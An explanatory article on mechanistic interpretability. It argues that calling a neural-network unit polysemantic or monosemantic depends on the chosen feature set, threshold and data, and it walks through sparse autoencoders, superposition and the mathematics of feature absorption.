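# How judgments of polysemanticity and monosemanticity depend on the chosen feature basis

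## Units, features and sparse autoencoders

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which take in numbers from the previous layer and each produce one number, called the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons automatically, so the people who build a network do not know in advance what a given neuron will respond to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained networks to work out what their parts do.

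A part of a network is *monosemantic* when it responds to one feature and *polysemantic* when it responds to several unrelated ones. *Features* are properties of inputs that researchers take the network to represent, such as "contains a dog", "is in French" or "has an edge at this angle". Researchers most often judge neurons this way, but they also judge other parts of a network, and *unit* can refer to any of these. Judging a unit either way requires a list of features, so changing the list can change the judgment.

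The field has no agreed definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not commit to any, but they wrote with one of them in mind, which defines features as whatever the neurons of a sufficiently large model would respond to.

### Activations and directions

The activations of one layer on one input form a vector, which is a list of numbers. For a layer of 512 neurons, this vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Each axis is a direction in that space, and any weighted mixture of neurons also defines a direction. For example, one direction might put weight 0.6 on neuron A and 0.8 on neuron B. If an input gives A an activation of 1 and B an activation of 2, the activation along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. One can then ask which inputs make this number large,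 just as for a single neuron.

Researchers became interested in directions because some of them turned out to be easy to interpret. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases, holding that a network represents a feature as a direction and the feature's intensity as the distance along it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak form, on which some features work this way, from a strong form, on which all of them do. The strong form is false for at least some models.

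Whether the neuron axes deserve special attention depends on the architecture. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which sets the axes apart from other directions and may encourage features to line up with them. Word embeddings have no such step. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to an embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically. There is therefore little point in trying to interpret the individual axes of such an embedding.

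### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Olah and colleagues tested whether the neuron responds to something cats and cars have in common. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until it makes the neuron fire strongly, so the finished image shows what activates the neuron. The images contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared property. AISafety.info, an introductory site, uses sleekness as a hypothetical example. If the neuron responded to sleekness, a large batch of images that excite it should include snakes and ferrets, but in experiments of this kind only cats and cars turn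 up. This test rules out sleekness and any other property that would show up in other objects, but someone has to think of each candidate and test it separately.

Other neurons in the same network look monosemantic. Curve detectors in one of its early layers respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. When Olah and colleagues rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. They gave seven lines of evidence for this interpretation, including an artificial version whose weights they set by hand, but acknowledged that some rare second kind of input might also activate the neurons.

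Polysemantic neurons make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and an investigator cannot tell from its strength alone which of them matters. Polysemantic neurons also occur in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Sharkey and colleagues point to the same behaviour in attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

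### Superposition

*Zoom In* tentatively attributed polysemantic neurons to what it called superposition. The term now means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features must lie along directions that overlap. The presence of one feature then looks slightly like the presence of those it overlaps with, an unwanted effect that researchers call interference.

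*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature, when present, adds 1 to the number, and the second subtracts 1. A nonlinear readout can treat a positive value as a sign of the first feature and a negative value as a sign of the second. This works whenever at most one feature is present. When both are, they cancel to 0 and the readout wrongly detects neither. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout, which cannot treat positive and negative values differently, can never recover more than half.

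Storing more features than there are dimensions works well only if the features are *sparse*, meaning absent from most inputs, and the readout is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn to do this through training alone. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, and every feature usually present, the network kept the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the researchers made the features sparser, networks of this kind began to keep more features than they had dimensions, at first in opposed pairs like the one above.

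If a real network stores features in superposition, as many overlapping directions, its neurons will be polysemantic. Many of those directions have some component along any given neuron's axis, so the neuron fires to some degree for many features. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition. Suppose two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

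Bricken and colleagues found a cause of polysemanticity other than superposition. Suppose the next word in a text is A, B, C or D with equal probability, each signalled by its own feature, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A perfectly but must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always chooses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though there is no superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each cause.

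### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition accounts for much of polysemanticity, the directions worth studying are not the neuron axes, and there are more of them than there are neurons. That rules out older tools such as principal component analysis, which can return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. To look for more, experimenters use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small neural network that they train on the activations of the first.

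The experimenter begins by running a great deal of text through the network under study and recording the activation vector $x$ at one chosen layer. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and sets every negative result to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative values to zero. The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $x$ has, and each entry is the activation of one *latent*. Because of the ReLU, a latent's activation can be exactly zero on an input, and ideally it is zero on most inputs.

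The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector. Every latent has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 in the activation space, and the collection of these directions is the *dictionary*. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activation of its latent, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following loss small on average over the recorded activations:

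$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and so discourages keeping many of them on. (The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the activations, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser.) The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. If $\lambda$ is zero, the loss doesn't limit how many latents are active on each input. If it is very large, the loss is lowest when every latent is off, even though the reconstruction is then poor.

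Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents. The training loss doesn't measure whether each latent responds to one thing, though experimenters hope that training this way will make the latents monosemantic. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat sparsity as a proxy for interpretability that may break down under enough optimisation.

Two settings especially affect which latents an autoencoder learns. The first is the dictionary size, or width, which is the number $n$ of latents. The experimenter fixes it before training, and it need not match the unknown number of features in the network. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors recorded from a layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on one with 4,096 latents. The second setting is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. In the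 design above, the experimenter controls L0 indirectly through $\lambda$. A later variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each input, so the experimenter sets L0 directly.

Many researchers, including Bricken and colleagues, call the latents themselves "features", which can be confusing. That usage assumes that the latents match the properties of the input that the autoencoder was meant to find. If "latent" refers to the dictionary entry and "feature" to the property of the input, we can still ask whether the two match.

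### Splitting, absorption and hedging

They often match imperfectly, and three kinds of mismatch have names.

In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a small dictionary. For example, if the small dictionary has a latent for mathematics, the larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*).

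*Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific latent already represents the general feature. A latent for words that start with S may activate on "sister" and "sand" but not on "short", because the dictionary also has a latent for the word "short" whose direction includes the starts-with-S component.

*Feature hedging* occurs when a dictionary is too narrow to give correlated features their own latents and merges them into one. If knives and forks nearly always appear together, for example, a narrow dictionary may represent a blend of the two with a single latent.

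*Component reuse* means that one component does the same operation for several distinct tasks, as when an attention head that copies an earlier word helps both to complete a list and to repeat a name. *Degeneracy* means that several different components can do the same job, so removing one of them may change very little.

Neither taking part in several tasks nor degeneracy amounts to polysemanticity, though both can make it harder to judge. The copying head takes part in two tasks, but it may still be monosemantic if one description covers what it responds to in both. Someone who counted tasks instead of features would call it polysemantic. Degeneracy is a relation among components and doesn't determine how many features each one responds to. It does make experiments harder to interpret, because a component may be able to do a task even if removing it has no effect on that task.

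### Why the verdict carries weight

Interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders as a remedy for polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, even one in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, for the reason the four-word example illustrates, so the researchers decomposed ordinary networks after training instead. They chose the sparse autoencoder over more powerful methods partly because a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the network cannot use. They presented the resulting latents as "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than the neurons.

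An experimenter can easily check part of that claim by putting the rebuilt activations back into the network and measuring how much worse it performs. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers did this to GPT-4 using a dictionary of 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. This test doesn't require a list of features, but it also doesn't show whether any latent is monosemantic, since a dictionary could reconstruct activations very well using latents that nobody can interpret.

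Someone still has to look at what makes a latent activate and decide whether it is one thing. Bricken and colleagues wanted a description of each latent's triggers that holds up on varied data and fits the latent's effects on later layers. They looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, like test loss for an ordinary network, but had found nothing satisfactory. They also left open whether networks really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. AISafety.info quotes Chris Olah, who worked on both *Zoom In* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, as saying that superposition had become "primarily an engineering problem", but names Ryan Greenblatt among the researchers who doubted that sparse autoencoders were much of a solution.

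## Why the verdict needs a stated feature set

The verdict that a unit is polysemantic or monosemantic depends on more than the list of features. It is a relation among five things:

- the unit, which has an activation $a(x)$ on every input $x$;
- the feature set $F$, the list of properties against which someone judges the unit;
- the distribution $D$ of inputs, such as English web text or photographs of objects;
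- the threshold $\tau$ for counting something as a response;
- the standard for "unrelated", which settles when two features on the list are two meanings and when they are variants of one.

One way to put these together starts from the unit's mean activation on inputs that have a feature $f$:

$$m(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,a(x) \mid x \text{ has } f\,]$$

The unit responds to $f$ if $m(f) \ge \tau$. To reach a verdict, we collect the features in $F$ that the unit responds to and group related ones together. The unit is monosemantic if there is one group and polysemantic if there are two or more. If there are none, the unit doesn't respond to any feature in $F$.

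Published verdicts depend on which meanings count as separate and how strong a response must be to count, even when these choices are not stated. The 2020 article *Curve Detectors*, about the InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curved edges, concludes that they are not polysemantic, although straight edges and angles also activate them weakly. It treats the weak responses as a natural extension of curve detection. Someone who used a lower threshold and counted "angle" as a separate meaning could call the neurons polysemantic from the same measurements. The choice of images also matters, because a sample may not reveal a rare second function.

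The standard for "unrelated" can be a number. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (O'Mahony, 2023) sorted a neuron's activating images by repeatedly merging the two closest groups until the distance between them passed a cut-off. For one neuron, any cut-off between about 16 and 28 left two groups, while a cut-off of 15 left three. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks descriptions of what triggers a neuron in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B into small "atomic" explanations. For one neuron, many of these were duplicates, so the raw count overstates the number of meanings and someone has to choose a rule for merging the explanations.

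### Published definitions

Under a purely geometric definition, a neuron would be polysemantic if more than one feature's direction had a nonzero weight on it. This definition needs no threshold, but it makes almost every neuron polysemantic, because few feature directions line up exactly with the neuron axes.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with three concepts and three dimensions. "Noun" is (1, 0, 0), "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1), so each neuron carries one concept. A change of coordinates turns them into (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and the system can still behave exactly as before. By the nonzero-weight rule, every neuron now carries all three concepts. But if a neuron counts as responding only when its activation is at least 1, the second neuron still responds only to "singular", because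 its activation is 7 for "singular", −3 for "noun" and −2.5 for "animal". The first neuron responds to "singular" and "animal" but not to "noun".

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) state most of the five terms explicitly. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it above zero. They call a neuron polysemantic if its set contains two concepts that share no inputs and that people regard as unrelated "at the chosen semantic granularity". They call polysemanticity "relative to the chosen concept family".

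Containing a concept is a strict condition. A neuron that fires on 99 per cent of dog photographs and 99 per cent of trumpet photographs contains neither concept, so it would not count as polysemantic even though it responds to both. In their experiments on a language model, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the condition and looked for units that fire on 70 per cent of a concept's inputs.

Their account of monosemanticity also applies to a whole layer. Different concepts must go to different neurons, so if each concept gets a single neuron, the layer needs at least as many neurons as concepts. A layer of 512 neurons cannot meet this condition for a list of 1,000 concepts, however it is organised. In any layer, a long enough list of concepts means some neurons must represent more than one concept.

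*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a causal condition. It defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour associated with both concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on Korean text and on HTTP requests, but later layers use it only when predicting Korean. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its responses alone, but not under the causal condition, because changing its activation on an HTTP request doesn't affect what the model does with the request.

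The definition requires "distinct" concepts, but the surrounding text refers to concepts that seem unrelated to humans. "Labrador" and "poodle" are distinct but hardly unrelated, so a neuron for dogs could be polysemantic under the first wording and monosemantic under the second. Barez and colleagues also allow concepts that people have no description for, and it is hard to see how anyone would judge whether two of those seem unrelated.

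### What a finer list does to the count

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In an invented example, 60 per cent of base64 tokens are letters, 30 per cent are digits and 10 per cent encode ordinary ASCII text. These three categories resemble a split that Bricken and colleagues measured in real dictionaries. The unit in the example has a mean activation of 5 on the letters, 4 on the digits and 0.5 on the encoded ASCII, and the threshold is 1.

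A coarse list has a single entry, "base64". The unit's mean activation on it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.25, so the unit responds to one feature. A fine list has three entries, and the unit responds to two of them, letters and digits. If any two entries count as unrelated, the unit is monosemantic under the coarse list and polysemantic under the fine one, even though its activations are the same.

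Changing the threshold or the mix of inputs moves the counts again:

| Threshold | Letters / digits / ASCII | Responses on coarse list | Responses on fine list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 4.1 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6% / 4% / 90% | 0 | 2 |

In the last row encoded ASCII dominates the data and pulls the mean for "base64" down to 0.91, just under the threshold.

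The fine list never gives a lower count than the coarse one in this table, and that holds generally when the finer features partition the coarser ones. This means that each coarse feature splits into parts that don't overlap, and that each part belongs to only one coarse feature. Suppose a coarse feature $f$ splits into parts $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and part $g_i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the inputs with $f$. Then

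$$m(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \, m(g_i)$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so if $m(f) \ge \tau$, at least one part must have $m(g_i) \ge \tau$. We can choose one such part for every coarse feature the unit responds to. The chosen parts are all different because no part belongs to two coarse features, so the unit responds to at least as many fine features as coarse ones.

A researcher who moves to a finer feature list of this kind, but has not yet grouped related features, should expect some units to look more polysemantic and none to look less so.

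The result fails if coarse features overlap. For example, a unit might fire at 10 on French legal text and at 0 on other French text and on English legal text, with all three equally common. Measured against the list "French, legal", its mean activation is 5 for each feature, so it responds to two features. Measured against a list of the three separate kinds of text, it responds to only one, because that list includes French legal text as its own feature.

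It also fails under some other rules for "responds". One such rule is that a unit responds to a feature only if that feature accounts for at least half of the unit's total activation. In the original base64 example, letters account for about 71 per cent, so the unit responds to one feature. If we split the letters evenly into capitals and lower case, with the same mean activation on both, each half accounts for about 35 per cent, and the unit responds to nothing on the list.

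The definition of "unrelated" can cancel the effect of using a finer feature list. Suppose two features count as related whenever they fall under the same coarse feature. Letters and digits both fall under base64, so they count as related, and the unit is monosemantic on the fine list just as it is on the coarse one. Two researchers can therefore use the same feature set and still disagree about granularity, if one groups letters with digits and the other doesn't.

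*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that detect a particular word. By the paper's measure, 67.3 per cent of these neurons respond to the word regardless of its meaning in context, and only 0.1 per cent are selective for one meaning. A neuron of the first kind might fire on "bank" whether the text is about money or rivers. It responds to one feature if the feature set lists word forms, but to two if it lists word meanings. The two meanings have so little in common that most standards would not group them into one feature. Metrics of polysemanticity tend to flag neurons like this, although "fires on the word *bank*" describes the neuron completely.

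### Changing the units instead

In all these examples the unit stays fixed and the features vary. A researcher can also hold the features fixed and choose different units.

In the earlier example of two perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees away from the axes of two neurons, A and B, the first feature gives activations of about 0.71 on A and 0.71 on B, and the second gives −0.71 on A and 0.71 on B. If a strong activation of either sign counts as a response, both neurons respond to both features and both are polysemantic. (If only positive activations count, A responds to the first feature alone.)

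The layer can also be read along two new directions, 0.71A + 0.71B and −0.71A + 0.71B. The first feature gives 1 and 0 on them, and the second gives 0 and 1. Rotating the axes back produces two monosemantic directions without changing the feature set or the network.

Polysemanticity is something people observe in units. Superposition is one explanation for it, but this example has no superposition. Rotating the axes can give each of two features in two dimensions its own axis, but no rotation can do this for three features in the same space. A method that removes polysemanticity by finding the right rotation may therefore do nothing about superposition.

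Multiplication gives another case without superposition, and this time the remedy is a different feature. A small network can multiply $x$ by $y$ using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Suppose some neurons in a network help to approximate $(x+y)^2$, and they fire when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large. An investigator who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find that such a neuron responds to two independent quantities, and would call it polysemantic. If the feature set contained $x+y$ instead of $x$ and $y$, the same neuron would be monosemantic.

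Units can also be regions of activation space rather than directions. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that neurons and their linear combinations may be the wrong units, because directions cannot describe how a network uses its nonlinearities. They proposed using polytopes, the regions within which a network with ReLU neurons behaves linearly. On this view, as *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) puts it, meaning can be monosemantic over regions even where directions are polysemantic. A direction might signal one thing in one region and something else in another, so a researcher who averaged over both would count two meanings.

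### If anything counts as a feature

Without limits on what may go on the feature list, the verdict is trivial, because any unit that sometimes fires can be made to count as monosemantic. The list could contain only two features, "an input on which this unit's activation reaches the threshold" and "any other input". The unit responds only to the first, so it is monosemantic. For the neuron that fires on cats and cars, the first feature is roughly "cat face or car front". The same method works for a neuron in ResNet50, another image classifier, that fires on lipstick and wild boars according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*.

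In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, the set of inputs that activates a neuron is itself a concept, even if no one has named it.

At the opposite extreme, each input counts as its own feature, so a unit that fires on a thousand photographs responds to a thousand features. Unless the standard for "unrelated" treats those photographs as related, only units that fire on exactly one input are monosemantic, and even a curve detector counts as polysemantic.

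A useful verdict therefore needs some restriction on which features to admit. There are three main candidates, and each runs into trouble.

### Features that people recognise as one thing

The most natural restriction is to allow only features that a person would recognise as a single thing, such as "dog" but not "cat face or car front". Most researchers rely on something like this when they inspect what activates a unit.

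But what people recognise can change, and the cat-and-car neuron is now the best example. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. According to the extracts in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he looked again at the images that activate the neuron, asked what one thing they might share, and almost at once saw a V shape.

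Other objects seem to fit the V-shape description too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and lists a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among the things that leave the neuron inactive. "Sleekness" lacked this kind of evidence from objects that are neither cats nor cars. The added examples make "V shape" more than a label for those two categories, though a handful of examples cannot show how many V-shaped things fail to activate the neuron.

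Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. This is weaker evidence because Head Topics is an aggregator. Under the reported wording, the neuron is polysemantic if the listed features are objects and monosemantic if they are shapes. Zhang and colleagues also hold that the two interpretations don't conflict.

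Cammarata calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". This is also the main objection to restricting features to those humans recognize. If a unit tracked the entropy of a physical system, someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see it respond to both heating and the mixing of two gases and would call it polysemantic, while a physicist would see it as tracking one quantity.

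Experiments suggest that such mismatches are common. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, for latents that match the concept "starts with this letter". They found a close match for only 5 per cent of autoencoder-letter pairs. The latent for B, for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it may track something like a B near the start. Judged against a list of first letters, that latent would look faulty, but the problem may be that the list omits the feature it responds to.

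Some critics go further and call "polysemanticity" a misnomer. Many neurons in language models, they argue, respond to one fairly abstract idea that appears in many forms, such as the closing remarks of a sales email. Words work the same way. English uses "gate" for garden gates and for gates that let vehicles through, and a speaker of a language with a separate word for each might think the English word had two meanings. These critics would rather talk of composition. Neurons carry primary ideas, and a network combines them into familiar concepts, much as "suspension bridge", "orange" and "San Francisco" together suggest the Golden Gate Bridge. (Linguists have their own reason to dislike the term, since they usually reserve "polysemy" for related meanings and call unrelated ones homonymy.)

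The complaint is fair for neurons that an outsider has described too narrowly. It is less convincing for a neuron that fires on both erotic stories and cooking instructions, even though both could fit under the theme of pleasure. Almost any two topics share a theme that broad, and accepting all such themes would mean counting "cat face or car front" as a single feature. Appealing to primary ideas also requires a feature set, because someone has to specify which ideas are primary.

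### Features with a short description

One might instead admit a feature only if it has a short description. This rule explains why "V shape" is a better candidate than a list of objects, and it gives researchers a reason to keep looking when a unit seems to need a list. In one language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. The base64 strings decoded to "pr" words and the Bengali translated to "pr" words, so one short description covered all three apparently arbitrary triggers.

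The length of a feature's description depends on the vocabulary. In a language with a single word for "cat face or car front", that description would be as short as "dog", so one cannot use simplicity to rule the feature out until the language of description is fixed. A short description also rarely fits a unit's activations perfectly, so one must decide how many exceptions to tolerate.

Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", later "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards the later triggers as offshoots of one idea. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

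The headline numbers depend on what counts as a separate meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Anyone who counted the offshoots as separate meanings would get a figure lower than 90 per cent.

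Comparing old results with new ones raises a similar problem. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now assigns one main meaning to roughly 70 per cent of a sample of 500. The earlier count required a short explanation that captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activations. "One main meaning" is a different test, and thezvi cautions against treating such jumps as like-for-like comparisons. Better tools may well account for much of the rise, but some of it could come from the change in standard.

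### Features that later layers can tell apart

The remaining proposal is to count features by how later layers use the neuron's output, rather than by what people find natural. The neuron carries two features if later layers can distinguish cats from cars, and one if they can't. An advantage of this test is that it uses the network's own distinctions. It also excludes some arbitrary feature lists, since it gives no reason to divide inputs that the network always processes the same way.

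The answer depends on whether later layers may use only this unit or everything in its layer. If the base64 unit's activation $a$ were always exactly 5 on letters and 4 on digits, a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 4.5)$ would output 0.5 for letters and 0 for digits, so it could separate them using this unit alone. If the activations on both letters and digits ranged widely between 3 and 6, no threshold would separate them reliably, although their means could still be 5 and 4.

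If later layers may use everything in the layer, the criterion treats far too many things as separate features. InceptionV1 has different output categories for cats and cars, so it must distinguish them. It could do so by combining a neuron for V shapes with others for fur or metal, so the V-shape neuron itself need not represent two features. The network also has different categories for different breeds of dog, so the criterion would make every neuron that responds to dogs in general polysemantic.

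*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* reports how accurately simple classifiers could recover a word's meaning from the activations of different groups of GPT-2 neurons. Accuracy was 41.9 per cent, close to chance, for neurons that detect a word regardless of its meaning, and 91.1 per cent for neurons selective for meaning. The distinction between a river bank and a savings bank can therefore be present in the network but almost absent from the neurons that detect the word. "Bank" counts as one feature if the feature set includes only what those neurons can pass on, and as two if it includes everything the whole network can distinguish.

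These classifiers show what information is available, but later layers may not use it. The causal condition of Barez and colleagues comes closer to testing use. A researcher could raise the cat-and-car neuron's activation and see whether the network becomes more confident about cats, about cars or about both. But a neuron for V shapes might well raise confidence in both, just as a neuron with two separate meanings would, so the researcher couldn't use the result to choose between the two descriptions.

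Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in something quite different when it fires together with another neuron, say one for socks. An intervention that tests the neuron on ordinary pictures of cats and cars would also miss any such role.

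## Mathematical results on what a sparse dictionary prefers

Researchers often get their feature set by training a sparse autoencoder and working out what each latent responds to, instead of arguing for a particular set. The training loss therefore affects which features they get, and it rewards only accurate reconstruction and low total activation. Several authors have worked out which dictionaries minimize this loss on data whose features they specified themselves. They found that splitting and absorption lower the loss even when the network represents every feature cleanly.

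### Absorption as a saving

Chanin and colleagues proved this for absorption with two features, a parent and a child. In the earlier example, the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent. The proof assumes that the network represents the features as perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, and that an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the features present. The word "sand" then gives $f_1$, "short" gives $f_1 + f_2$, and "table" gives zero.

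The proof compares a family of autoencoders, each with one latent for S and one for "short". A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent's direction the "short" latent has taken over:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad d_1 = f_1 \qquad \text{(S latent)}$$

$$z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot x), \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1 \qquad \text{("short" latent)}$$

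At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches one feature. At $\delta = 1$ the direction of the "short" latent contains the whole parent direction, and the S latent switches off on "short". The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

| Input | S latent | "short" latent | Rebuilt vector | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ | 1 |
| "short" | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ | $2-\delta$ |
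| "table" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $p_{10}$ be the share of inputs that have the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the share that have both. The average total activation, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by $\lambda$, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

With $p_{11} = 0.1$ and $p_{10} = 0.3$, the sparsity term (before weighting by $\lambda$) falls from 0.5 without absorption to 0.4 with full absorption. The reconstruction error is zero throughout, so full absorption has the lowest loss in the family for any positive $\lambda$.

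The proof leaves out one constraint. Experimenters usually hold dictionary directions at length 1, but $f_2 + \delta f_1$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Shrinking it to length 1 means raising the latent's activation by the same factor, which uses up some of the saving. The average becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

This still decreases throughout the range from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, where it reaches $0.1 \times \sqrt{2} + 0.3$, or about 0.44. Just under three-fifths of the reduction remains.

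No dictionary that reconstructs these inputs exactly and has no constant vector can have a lower average total activation. A sum of unit vectors with positive weights is never longer than the sum of the weights, so the total activation on an input is at least the length of its vector, which is 1 for "sand" and $\sqrt{2}$ for "short". Averaging these lengths over the inputs gives the same 0.44.

TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but a similar trade-off applies. Full absorption represents "short" with one latent instead of two, which frees a place for another latent that can reduce reconstruction error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that reconstruction error can also favour blended latents directly if the experimenter sets L0 too low.

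The nesting need not be perfect either. Suppose the child occurs without the parent on a small share $p_{01}$ of inputs. The "short" latent then adds an unwanted $\delta f_1$ on those inputs, for an error of $\delta^2$. Within the same family, the loss is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or at 1 if this exceeds 1. With $\lambda = 0.02$, $p_{11} = 0.095$ and $p_{01} = 0.005$, the result is 0.19, and holding the directions at length 1 lowers it to about 0.16. The S latent would still fire on most occurrences of the child, but more weakly than usual. Chanin and colleagues saw this partial absorption when they trained autoencoders on artificial data in which 5 per cent of the child's occurrences lacked the parent.

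### What the proof leaves open

Chanin and colleagues state that the conclusion holds only if the autoencoder learns weights of the assumed form. Even if one dictionary provably has a lower loss than another, training may not find it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that none of 200 training runs on nested artificial features fully recovered the features or merged them, despite near-perfect reconstruction.

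Calling the absorbed dictionary wrong is also problematic. The example has three possible activation vectors, $0$, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. A network with two features that never occur together would produce the same three vectors if it represented "an S-word other than *short*" along $f_1$ and "*short*" along $f_1 + f_2$. The fully absorbed dictionary would be correct for that network. An autoencoder is trained only on the activations, so it cannot distinguish the two networks.

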